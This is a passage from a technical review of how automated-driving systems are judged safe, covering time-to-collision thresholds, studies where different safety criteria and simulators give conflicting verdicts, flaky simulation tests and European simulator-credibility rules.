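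A neural network uses details of the situation, such as the speeds and directions of the two vehicles, to predict a distribution of normal gaps, with a long tail towards large ones. The risk score rises as the current gap falls further into the lower end of that distribution. Suppose the typical gap between two cars at some speed is 20 metres, and the logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 8% of drivers would then leave less than 10 metres, and about 0.3% less than 5 metres, so a 5-metre gap gets a very high score. In a slow queue with a typical gap of 6 metres, 36% of drivers leave less than 5 metres, so the same gap is ordinary. TTC can't distinguish the two situations when both cars are travelling at the same speed, because it is infinite in each.

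Jiao and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than existing measures and gave earlier warnings in rear-end, merging and crossing encounters. Adding information about the surroundings and the preceding second of driving improved it further. The direction of the other vehicle, the movements in that second and the state of the road surface, which TTC does not take into account, had the greatest effect on the score.

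However, how unusual a situation is doesn't always match how dangerous it is. If most drivers on a motorway follow one second behind the next car, the method learns that one second is normal, although Germany recommends 1.8 seconds. An ADS could then tailgate as most drivers do and still score well. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that fitting a curve to normal driving doesn't directly teach the network to rank situations by how close they are to a collision. The paper therefore retrains the same network on pairs of situations, using only the information about which one is riskier.

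Jiao's method did worse than ordinary TTC in tests by Luo and colleagues, so it is too early to treat it as a better measure in general. Its warnings may be useful to a driver or a brake controller, where a false alarm does little harm, well before anyone trusts the same score to fail a vehicle.

### Limits made for human drivers

Even if near misses reliably predicted crashes, a test would still need a threshold for what counts as a near miss. The most common TTC threshold is 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues use it to mark safety-critical conflicts on their maps, citing a 1994 study by Sayed and others. The figure thus comes from research on human-driven traffic that long predates ADS testing.

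A fixed time-to-collision threshold isn't a natural boundary. In the Leeds simulations, the cut-off below which the curve fitted close encounters well ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 seconds, depending on the junction and the run, although the same learned model drove all the cars. Such a cut-off is a statistical choice and doesn't mark the start of danger. But if five similar junctions need different values, there is little reason to expect one value to suit motorways, car parks and roundabouts.

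New data sets still have limits of this kind built into their results. In *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) used a language model to generate 300,000 driving scenarios and ran them in a simulator. Fixed rules then labelled each run as a safe arrival, a safe stop, inefficient or unsafe, using measures such as minimum TTC and distance to the vehicle ahead. The labels are for training and evaluating other AI models. A model trained on them will learn whatever limit the rules contain, and its users may never know about it.

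One objection to the 1.5-second threshold is that an automated driving system (ADS) reacts faster than a person. The table uses the formula behind the EU's cut-in limit to show how much reaction time matters. The formula adds the delay before braking to the closing speed divided by twice the deceleration. Both columns assume braking at 6 m/s², with a delay of 1.5 seconds for the human driver and 0.25 seconds for the ADS.

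| Closing speed | TTC needed by a human driver | TTC needed by an ADS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 60 km/h | 2.9 s | 1.6 s |
| 100 km/h | 3.8 s | 2.6 s |

The faster reaction cuts the required time by 1.25 seconds in every row. At 20 km/h that is most of the total, so a limit of 1.5 seconds is far too strict for the ADS. At 100 km/h most of the time is needed for braking, which a computer can't shorten, and the same limit is too lax. Multiplying the limit by a fixed factor doesn't adapt it correctly to automated vehicles, because only the reaction time changes. A limit that rises with closing speed fits both kinds of driver better, and only the reaction time needs adjusting.

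Some researchers, including Morando and others in 2018, have changed the TTC limit for automated vehicles. The change makes sense as a reflection of what the vehicle can handle, but it complicates comparison with human drivers. In the worked example, 200 encounters had a TTC below 1.5 seconds and 45 had one below 1.0. If an evaluator counted conflicts at 1.5 seconds for human drivers and at 1.0 for the ADS, the ADS would have more than 75% fewer conflicts even if it drove identically. Reporting results for both at both limits avoids this problem.

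A lower limit is justified only when the ADS is the one that has to react. If an automated taxi pulls out in front of a human driver, that driver needs enough time to react, however quick the taxi's computer is. The European Commission's junction rule follows this principle. Drivers behind the ADS also need time to react. If the ADS follows the car ahead at a TTC only a machine could handle, it will sometimes have to brake very hard, and the driver behind may not manage to do the same.

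## How far the choice of criterion changes the verdict

Several research teams have each judged a single set of runs by several criteria. The number of failures can differ by a factor of more than 20 between criteria, and the stricter of two criteria in one kind of run can be the more lenient in another.

### Late braking and side impacts

The largest of these comparisons comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*. They took situations from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways:

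- 362 cut-ins by a slower car
- 819 cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one
- 482 cases of the car ahead braking at more than 2 m/s²

Nobody crashed in the recordings, so the researchers moved the vehicles closer together. They ran each situation ten times, with starting time gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2.

Four driver models each took the ego vehicle's place for 16,630 runs. The section on reference drivers covers three of them: the Japanese model, the Fuzzy Safety Model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The fourth, called the limit model here, brakes at 6 m/s² 0.35 seconds after TTC falls to Regulation 157's limit for cut-ins. A run could fail by contact, by a TTC under 1 second, or by a brake threat number (BTN) over 0.8.

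| Driver model | Cut-ins: contact | Cut-ins: TTC | Cut-ins: BTN | Car ahead brakes: contact | Car ahead brakes: TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit model | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 | 2,202 | 4,819 |
| Japanese model | 538 | 457 | 677 | 1,303 | 3,221 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 | 6 | 26 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 205 | 476 | 15 | 32 |
| Runs per model | 3,620 | 3,620 | 3,620 | 4,820 | 4,820 |

In cut-ins, the limit model has the second-fewest collisions but is by far the worst of the four by TTC, because it brakes as late as it can. If it closes on a slower car at 10 m/s, for example, its limit is 1.18 seconds, so it reacts when the gap is 11.8 metres. When the brakes come on, 8.3 metres remain and TTC is 0.83 seconds, already under the 1-second line. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes all 8.3 metres. The model is built to stop closing just as the gap runs out, so if the other car holds its speed,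 the model fails the TTC criterion whenever it has to brake. It fails on BTN for nearly the same reason. It needs 6 m/s² out of an assumed maximum of 7.59, a ratio of 0.79 even before counting the time the brakes take to build up force.

RSS shows the opposite pattern, with 266 collisions but only 157 TTC failures. At least 109 of its collisions therefore passed the TTC criterion, as did at least 182 of the Fuzzy Safety Model's 387. In many cut-ins the other car hits the ego vehicle from the side, and de Gelder and Op den Camp calculate TTC and BTN only for a vehicle that is in front and overlaps the ego vehicle's path. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 6 metres behind a car in the next lane that is 5 m/s slower. If that car moves over at 1 m/s and the sideways gap is 1.6 metres, they touch after 1.6 seconds, when the ego vehicle has gained 8 metres. Its nose is then 2 metres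 past the other car's rear bumper, so the cars collide side to side without the other car ever having been directly in front.

Some runs fail only the collision check and others fail only the TTC limit, so a TTC limit can't replace a collision check, however strict it is. A test can easily apply both, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the side impacts. Under nuPlan's at-fault rule, many of them would not count against an ego vehicle that stayed in its lane.

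Whether TTC or BTN is stricter also depends on the scenario. The Japanese model fails more cut-ins by BTN than by TTC, but in cut-outs it has 1,219 TTC failures and 366 BTN failures. If the other car holds its speed, a TTC of 1 second corresponds to a BTN of 0.8 at a closing speed of about 44 km/h. Below that speed TTC reaches its limit first, and above it BTN does. The gap between criteria is widest in the limit model's 8,190 cut-outs, with 195 collisions and 4,623 TTC failures.

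These counts are a poor guide to how often such failures happen on the road. Most drivers would not cut in 0.2 seconds ahead of a faster car, and the recorded car in these runs cannot adjust its motion. The counts do show how much the verdict depends on the criterion when the runs are hard.

### Simplified scenarios

The verdict also depends on how faithfully a test reproduces what the other car did, and this effect differs from one criterion to the next. Regulation 157 describes a cut-in by a few numbers and assumes that the other car keeps its speed. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran each recorded situation again in simplified form and compared the verdicts using the F1 score:

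F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Recall here is the share of failures in the recorded version that also occur in the simplified one, and precision is the share of failures in the simplified version that also occur in the recorded one. If 100 runs fail in the recorded version, and 80 of these and 20 others fail in the simplified version, then recall, precision and F1 are all 0.8.

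For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration to the regulation's description improved the score. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made it much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed runs that it had passed in the recorded version. The limit model was an exception under TTC and BTN, where its verdicts depended so heavily on the other car's acceleration that including it mattered more than getting the lane change right. The best results generally came from a statistical method that reduces the whole recorded motion to four or five numbers.

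When the car ahead brakes, the regulation's description of the scenario missed many failures. Yet every simplification scored a perfect 1 for the limit model under TTC and BTN, because that model failed 4,819 of the 4,820 recorded runs. When nearly every run fails, even a crude simplification is very unlikely to give a wrong verdict. A good score under one criterion is therefore not evidence that the same simplified scenario will work for another.

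De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that Regulation 157 require manufacturers to justify their simplification, taking into account the system, the type of scenario and the metric. They also suggest replaying recorded scenarios alongside the simplified ones. Both proposals are sensible, although replays can only cover recorded situations.

### A pass that looks both timid and aggressive

A full driving system might give clearer results than simple driver models. A University of Michigan team tested one, the open-source software Autoware, using a two-part method set out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving-licence exam. It checks 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in, in prepared cases and records whether each run ends in a collision. The Driving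 Intelligence Test puts the vehicle into continuous simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate with importance sampling.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. All Autoware ratings below come from simulation, and the software received the true positions of other road users, so the ratings don't reflect its object detection.

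The difficulty of each case is based on human driving. For cut-ins, the team calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid contact and compared this with how hard drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. Cases that need 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² are low-risk. The high-risk band runs from 4.41 m/s², which about one recorded driver in a hundred exceeded, to 7.06 m/s², the assumed limit of grip on a dry road. Cases below 0.27 m/s² are left out as too easy, and those above 7.06 m/s² as impossible. Autoware drove each of the resulting 36 cut-ins three times at about 30 km/h and passed because it never touched the other car.

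The team then rated how cautious each run was, on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. For TTC, they compare the run with two reference responses to the same case, one that brakes instantly and one that brakes after 1.5 seconds, a typical human delay:

score = ln(*T*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *T*) ÷ ln(*T*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *T*<sub>1.5</sub>)

*T* is the run's minimum TTC, and *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1.5</sub> are the minimum TTCs of the two references. A score from 0 to 1 is normal, 1.5 or more is aggressive, and below −0.5 is ultra-conservative. If *T*<sub>0</sub> is 1.2 seconds and *T*<sub>1.5</sub> is 0.6 seconds, a run with a *T* of 0.85 seconds scores 0.5, and a run with a *T* above 1.7 seconds is ultra-conservative.

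The second rating uses the gap ratio, the smallest gap in the run divided by the gap at the start. A ratio below 0.2 is rated aggressive, and a ratio above 0.8 is rated ultra-conservative. Liu and colleagues call these limits engineering calibrations, so unlike the TTC references, they are not based on human driving data.

| Runs out of 108 | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
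|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, by TTC | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 98 |
| Cut-in, by gap ratio | 3 | 15 | 36 | 34 | 20 |
| Car drifts into the lane, by TTC | 9 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 71 |
| Car drifts into the lane, by gap ratio | 55 | 16 | 18 | 13 | 6 |

Autoware is extremely timid in cut-ins when judged by TTC, but roughly average by gap ratio. All 108 runs were normal by a third measure, the time the vehicle takes to get back to speed.

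The reference responses probably explain much of the TTC result. In cut-ins they aim for a final clearance of zero, so their TTC becomes very low as the gap closes, and almost any vehicle that leaves some room will seem overly cautious by comparison. The gap ratio has a different weakness, because it ignores the actual distance. If a car cuts in 1.5 metres ahead and the gap never falls below 1 metre, the ratio is 0.67, which counts as conservative, though few passengers would agree. The ratio also depends on the starting position, since all 12 runs with a starting gap of nearly 5 metres or more were classed as ultra-conservative.

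The measures conflict more sharply when the other car drifts partly into the lane. Autoware also passed this test without a collision in 108 runs. By TTC, 66% of the runs were ultra-conservative, while by the gap ratio 51% were aggressive. In 31 runs the ego vehicle pulled alongside the other car, with its nose past the other's rear bumper, and at least 22 of these were not aggressive by TTC. Driving alongside a drifting car can be dangerous, but it can be harmless if there is enough room sideways, which neither rating measures.

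Each skill also gets one combined rating, which is aggressive if any measure gives an aggressive result. The published totals for cut-ins show that ultra-conservative ranks next, ahead of normal. A run that is ultra-conservative by TTC and normal by gap ratio is therefore rated ultra-conservative, and 79% of the cut-ins get that rating. A different order of priority would have made normal the most common rating for the same runs.

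The log shows that Autoware braked at an average of 1.7 to 2.1 m/s² in every cut-in, whether the case required 0.1 m/s² or 4.9. This finding is more useful than any of the ratings. The collision verdict does not show that the braking hardly changed with the danger, and an engineer would want to know why.

### Eight failures and one crash rate

Autoware failed 8 of the 14 skills. A single collision is enough to fail a skill, so Autoware failed both turning left across oncoming traffic, where it collided in 2.6% of runs, and responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%. A pass doesn't rule out a collision rate as high as the left turn's. Even if all 108 cut-in runs are treated as independent, a vehicle that collides in 2.6% of cut-ins would have about a 6% chance of passing.

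In the second part of the method, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town and crashed an estimated 3 times per 1,000 miles (1,600 km), roughly a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The cut-in results alone would suggest that Autoware was overcautious. The crash rate is a much better guide to whether Autoware should carry passengers, but it doesn't show which driving skills need improvement.

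The physical tests were separate and much smaller. On the university's track, a Tesla passed all ten cases of the two skills the team tested. Autoware drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars and once hit a virtual car that ran a red light. An at-fault rule could excuse this crash, as in the earlier red-light example, but Liu and colleagues think a more proactive manoeuvre could have avoided it.

### Thirty-three metrics and no consensus

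*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 metrics, in up to 51 versions, for one vehicle following another on a straight road. TTC was designed for this situation, so the metrics had a good chance to agree. The NHTSA-funded study used the highD data set, in which nearly all of the driving is safe, and a set of 1,554 staged events from track tests of seven cars, including many near misses and 117 collisions.

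The metrics' outputs are in seconds, metres, m/s² or yes/no, so they can't be compared directly. For metrics that give a number, Singh and colleagues take every pair of moments in the data and check which one each metric rates as more dangerous. The agreement index is the share of pairs that two metrics rank the same way. For yes-or-no metrics, it is the share of moments that get the same verdict from both. Two metrics that ranked moments at random would agree on about half of the pairs.

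The average over all comparisons was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Modified TTC differs from TTC only in assuming that both vehicles keep their present acceleration instead of their present speed, yet the two agreed on only 67% of pairs in ordinary motorway traffic.

| Type of output | Motorway recordings | Staged track events |
|---|---|---|
| Number for each moment | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Yes or no for each moment | 0.73 | 0.92 |

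The 0.92 agreement can hide large differences, because two metrics that each flag 5% of moments as dangerous still agree on 90% of all moments even if they never flag the same ones. On the motorway, though, some of the disagreement is artificial. The original Regulation 157 covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, and the study counts every faster moment behind another car as unsafe under that rule, so most motorway driving fails.

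The differences matter most when somebody has to choose between vehicles. Five of the cars in the track data had enough recordings to compare:

| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per distance driven (relative scale) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Moments with TTC under 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Moments unsafe by the Fuzzy Safety Model | 6.0% | 14.2% | 30.2% | 7.5% | 28.6% |
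| Moments unsafe by RSS (two of three settings) | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% |

Car 7 is the worst by collisions and by RSS, car 5 by TTC and by the Fuzzy Safety Model, and car 6 by a statistical measure that estimates how likely a car is to leave a set of safe states. The middle rankings change even more between criteria. Car 4 never collided, but it spent almost three times as large a share of its time at a low TTC as car 6, which did collide. Cars 5 and 7 are worse than car 1 by all of these measures, so when vehicles differ greatly, their ranking can stay the same under a different criterion.

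Researchers often justify a new metric by showing that it behaves like established ones in a few examples. Singh and colleagues conclude that when the established metrics disagree this much, a new one will nearly always agree with some of them.

### Scoring metrics against the point of no return

Agreement between metrics doesn't tell us which one is right. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares them with a standard that doesn't depend on any of them, the moment when a collision became unavoidable. The log shows what every other vehicle did next, so no prediction is needed. At each moment, a program searches for a path over the next two seconds that would keep the ego vehicle clear of all the others within the limits of tyre grip. If there is none, a collision is unavoidable, and a good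 metric should have raised an alarm by then.

They scored three metrics with different assumptions about the other vehicle:

- TTC, with its usual assumption of constant speed, considers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane.
- The PEGASUS metric, from a German research project, assumes that it keeps its speed and heading, and works out how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake or steer.
- MPrISM, which NHTSA developed, assumes that one other vehicle does its worst to cause a collision while the ego vehicle does its best to escape.

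In one simulated crash, a car cut in sharply, and only MPrISM raised an alarm by the time the crash was unavoidable. The PEGASUS metric assumed the car would hold its heading, and TTC did not count the car because it was still in the next lane. In a normal overtaking manoeuvre, MPrISM raised a false alarm, predicting a collision within 0.6 seconds because the slower car might have swerved. The other two correctly raised no alarm. All three missed a crash in which both cars moved into the same lane. MPrISM missed it because it represents the vehicles as circles, which didn't overlap in its prediction even though the real outlines did.

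The full test used 5,050 simulated trips of 400 metres on a three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. MPrISM caught the largest share of dangerous moments but raised more false alarms. The PEGASUS metric generally caught more than TTC at a similar rate of false alarms. TTC had the smallest area under the curve, the measure Luo and colleagues used to test their risk score. Yan and colleagues also replayed a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a driver failed to give way. MPrISM raised an alarm 0.7 seconds before the crash became unavoidable, and the PEGASUS metric raised one 0.5 seconds before. TTC raised none because the other car was never ahead in the same lane.

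They recommend MPrISM for a safeguard inside the vehicle, which should miss as little as possible, and the PEGASUS metric for a test of a vehicle's performance, which should avoid false alarms. Part of this difference comes from the chosen settings. Yan, Feng and colleagues warn in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a shorter account of the same method, that the results are very sensitive to those settings.

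The proportion of crashes in the test set also affects what share of a metric's alarms are genuine. Suppose a metric raises an alarm in 45 of 50 crashes and in 1% of 5,000 safe trips. Nearly half of its alarms are then genuine. If the alarm rates stayed the same but crashes were as rare as they are in Michigan traffic, only about one alarm in 15,000 would be genuine.

Yan and colleagues count every alarm in a trip without a collision as false, because near misses are hard to define objectively. This is a fair way to find out which metric best predicts crashes, but it can't settle whether a run with a near miss should fail. Supporters of graded measures want to fail some runs that end without contact, and this scoring treats every such failure as a mistake.

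### What the disagreements have in common

Many of the disagreements occur where a metric has no value. In the side impacts, TTC was never calculated, and at the roundabout there was no vehicle ahead to measure it against. Software usually records such cases as an infinite TTC, which passes every limit. Evaluators could avoid mistaking these runs for good driving by counting them separately, as runs to which the criterion could not be applied. With RSS in the cut-ins, that count would have included many of the 109 or more collisions that passed on TTC.

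When the metrics do have values, the choice of criterion changes the verdict most for vehicles that brake late. RSS fails 0.1% of runs by contact and 0.5% by TTC when the car ahead brakes, so the choice hardly matters. In the same scenario, the limit model fails 46% by contact and almost 100% by TTC. Results that change sharply with the criterion therefore show that the vehicle often leaves very little room.

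Luo and colleagues' two planners ranked in opposite orders on collision rate and mean risk, as cars 5 and 7 do on collisions and TTC. A developer who chooses the criterion after seeing the results can therefore often find one that favours its own system. Fixing the criteria before the first run prevents this. Publishing the failures under each criterion separately also helps, since a combined score depends on a weighting or order of priority that somebody had to choose.

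## What simulator errors do to each criterion

Criteria fixed in advance still give wrong verdicts if the simulator is wrong, because a pass is useful only if the vehicle would also have passed on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false confidence, where a simulator fails to expose a failure that happens in reality, from false alarms, where engineers investigate a failure that happens only in the simulator. Only 34 of the studies compare safety outcomes such as collisions or TTC, and only 8 report pass/fail or disengagement rates. Far more compare sensor data or the vehicle's path, which may look realistic even when the verdict is wrong.

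### Four sources of error

In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle that brakes after 1.5 seconds, at an assumed 6 m/s², comes within 1.7 metres of the other car. If the real tyres and brakes provide less than about 4.6 m/s², the cars collide, so a simulator with too much grip would pass a vehicle that crashes in reality.

Sensor models can be wrong in either direction. Many simulators avoid the problem by giving the software the true positions of other road users, which removes the detection delay from the test. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, each extra tenth of a second of delay uses up 0.83 metres, so the 1.7 metres are gone after 0.2 seconds.

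Scripted traffic does not react to the ego vehicle. If the other driver responded one second after crossing the line by accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the run in which the ego vehicle brakes after 2 seconds would end with the cars a metre apart instead of in a collision. If the other driver braked at 1.5 m/s² instead, the run that ended with the cars 1.7 metres apart would become a collision.

Timing can also differ between runs of the same test. The modules of a driving system exchange messages during the simulation, and the order and delay of those messages can vary with the load on the computer. Huai, Chen and Garcia attribute varying test outcomes to this random timing.

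### The same error under different criteria

The table shows the effects of three simulator errors in one situation. The ego vehicle is 15 metres behind another car, closes at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². The TTC and DRAC values are from when braking starts.

| Measure | No error | Gap 0.5 m shorter | Closing speed 1 m/s higher | Braking 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest gap | 6.7 m | 6.2 m | 4.9 m | 5.7 m |
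| TTC | 1.50 s | 1.45 s | 1.36 s | 1.40 s |
| DRAC | 3.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

None of the errors changes the collision verdict, but a rule that requires a TTC of at least 1.5 seconds when braking starts would pass the run without errors and fail the other three. Near contact, the collision verdict is more sensitive to error than TTC. If the closest gap is 0.3 metres, a position error of 0.5 metres can turn a pass into a collision, while at a closing speed of 10 m/s the same error changes TTC by only 0.05 seconds. Errors can change either verdict when the result is near that criterion's threshold. A wrong collision verdict is more serious because it can hide a crash, whereas a wrong TTC verdict in this example concerns a vehicle with metres to spare.

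TTC reacts more strongly to errors in speed. For small errors, it changes by

gap ÷ (closing speed)²

for each m/s. With a gap of 15 metres, that is 0.15 seconds per m/s when closing at 10 m/s, and 15 seconds per m/s when closing at 1 m/s. The second figure is usually harmless, because TTC is then 15 seconds, far above any limit.

For a verdict, the sensitivity of TTC to closing speed matters at the limit, where it equals the limit divided by the closing speed. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, the sensitivity is 0.15 seconds per m/s at a closing speed of 10 m/s but 1.5 seconds per m/s at 1 m/s. TTC verdicts are therefore least reliable when vehicles close slowly at short range. The gentle stop behind a queue described earlier had a minimum TTC of 1.4 seconds. If the vehicle stops 2.5 metres from the last car instead of 2, the minimum rises to 1.6 seconds, which turns a fail into a pass.

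At crossings, a tiny position error can switch time-to-collision (TTC) between a finite value and infinity, as a 2-centimetre shift did in Luo and colleagues' work. Post-encroachment time (PET) changes gradually, so a half-metre error moves it by 0.05 seconds for a car at 10 m/s and by 0.36 seconds for a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s.

Comparing the system under test with a reference driver can cancel some simulator errors. For example, if both use the same vehicle physics, too much grip on the simulated road makes both stop too easily. But the Japanese driver model in Regulation 157 brakes at a prescribed 7.6 m/s², so an error in the tyre model affects only the system under test. Errors in the sensor model do not cancel either, because the reference driver has no simulated camera or radar.

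Simulator errors distort crash rates estimated from many runs most when they always go in the same direction. Suppose the closest gaps in a set of simulated cut-ins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. About one run in 2,300 then ends in contact. If every real gap is half a metre shorter, the real rate is about one in 740. The error changes fewer than one verdict in 1,000, but the real crash rate is about three times the simulated one, and running more simulations does not reduce the error.

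### Identical tests, different verdicts

Engineers can measure part of the error in the simulator alone, by rerunning the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant variation in CARLA between runs with the same starting conditions and history. A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

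In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran 1,000 random tests per driving system (100 for Transfuser, which was slow to run), each ten times. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

| Requirement | CARLA's built-in driver | Pylot (several neural networks) | Transfuser (one neural network) | BeamNG's built-in driver |
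|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of other vehicles | 7% | 6% | 4% | 74% |
| Keep clear of fixed objects and pavements | 16% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Stay in lane | 6% | 1% | 40% | 67% |
| Reach the destination | 4% | 0% | 0% | 23% |

Most thresholds were at or near zero, so the first row is close to a collision verdict. The differences between columns reflect the driving software as well as the simulator. In a fifth set-up, which tested only lane keeping on an empty road in BeamNG, 1% of tests were flaky.

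Between identical runs, the measured values changed much more often than the verdicts. With CARLA's built-in driver, the closest distance to another vehicle varied noticeably in 645 of the 1,000 tests, but the verdict changed in only 66. This noise therefore affects yes-or-no verdicts much less than it affects comparisons of minimum distance or TTC between software versions. A difference between two versions means little if identical runs differ by as much.

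Discarding the flaky tests would be a mistake. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of them and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared. In nine, the ego vehicle hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Single runs also miss failures. One run per test found 19 Pylot tests that broke the rule on distance to other vehicles, while taking the worst of ten runs found 66. Even ten runs can miss a crash, since a test that ends in one 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

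The problem also appears in more recent work. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. A longer study of the same two simulators by Osikowicz and colleagues found that 43.6% of scenarios were flaky.

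A deterministic simulator gives the same verdict every time, which helps engineers trace a fault. But small timing differences on the road could produce other verdicts, so a car may pass every run only because of the timing the simulator happened to use.

Another approach is to compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a result as more reliable if two simulators agree on it. *SimFusion* (2026) combined fast, simple simulators with slower, detailed ones, and re-ran scenarios in the detailed ones when outcomes were inconsistent. Comparing simulators can remove faults specific to one of them. But as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, simulators that agree with each other may still not match the road, since they may contain the same mistake.

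### Simulated tests repeated on a track

Finding such shared mistakes requires driving the scenario with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated halfway across. They simulated 1,294 versions on a detailed copy of a Californian test track and called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% were unsafe. They then drove seven of the versions, two unsafe and five safe, in 23 runs on the real track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

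| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous versions, since five of the six unsafe track runs came from the two it had marked as unsafe. It predicted distances much less accurately. In 17 of the 23 runs the car stayed further from the dummy on the track than in simulation, and the average difference was 1.5 metres on the safe side. But in one run the car came 3.9 metres closer than predicted, so a comfortable pass in simulation was a near-collision on the track.

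Track results also vary between runs, so they are an imperfect reference. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and the minimum distance in four runs of one version ranged from 2.1 to 6.2 metres. When Fremont and colleagues simulated recorded track runs five times each with the same inputs, the simulated paths also differed from one another, though by much less than they differed from the track paths.

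The only collision in the 23 runs shows that the criteria can disagree on real data. The car crept forward and hit the dummy, with a minimum TTC of 2.10 seconds. A limit of 1.5 seconds would have passed this run and failed one with a minimum of 1.32 seconds that was safe by the distance rule. This is partly because the calculation used the distance between centres, which is still about two metres at contact. A car closing at 1 m/s therefore has a TTC of two seconds at impact. The simulator and the track need the same definition of TTC, preferably one based on the outlines, before their verdicts are compared.

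Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before that collision. A simulator that supplies true positions could not reproduce this fault. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez, 2025) compares pure software simulation, a real vehicle linked to a simulator, a mix of real and virtual surroundings, and full real-world tests. It identifies conditions under which failures do not carry over and separates the effects of perception, steering and braking, and driving behaviour.

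Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for more paired results like those in the table above, with separate figures for routine scenarios and those near a pass limit. Seven versions of one scenario, driven with software from January 2019, are too few to show how often today's simulators give the wrong verdict.

### What regulators ask for

The European Commission makes manufacturers show that a simulator is credible before its results can support an approval. Under its 2022 rules, which the March 2026 amendment leaves unchanged on this point, the manufacturer has to:

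- explain the assumptions and limits of its models and identify the inputs that affect the results most;
- compare the simulator with real measurements, for which the rules suggest metrics such as TTC and the moment braking starts;
- justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test;
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add "proper safety margins" to match.

The rules don't set a number for the acceptable difference or the margin. The approval authority assesses the documentation and may run its own physical tests. This flexibility makes sense because a parking test and a motorway test need different accuracy, but it also lets two manufacturers use very different margins for the same cut-in.

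ISO (2026) published a scheme for qualifying simulators, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October 2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme assesses how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. It can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements. It covers open-loop and closed-loop set-ups, but not the validation of individual models, such as a tyre or radar model, or the evaluation of the ADS itself. The manufacturer and the authority therefore still have to decide how close a simulated pass may come to a collision, even when the simulator is qualified.

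### How large a margin would have to be

When the errors are known, the same arithmetic gives the size of the margin. Suppose the simulator's positions may be wrong by 0.5 metres, the real vehicle may start braking 0.1 seconds later, and it may brake 10% less hard than the simulated 6 m/s². The table shows how much of the gap each error uses up if all three reduce it.

| Closing speed | Position | Delay | Weaker braking | Closest gap needed in simulation | The same margin as time |
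|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 0.24 s |
| 60 km/h | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | 2.6 m | 4.7 m | 0.28 s |
| 100 km/h | 0.5 m | 2.8 m | 7.1 m | 10.4 m | 0.38 s |

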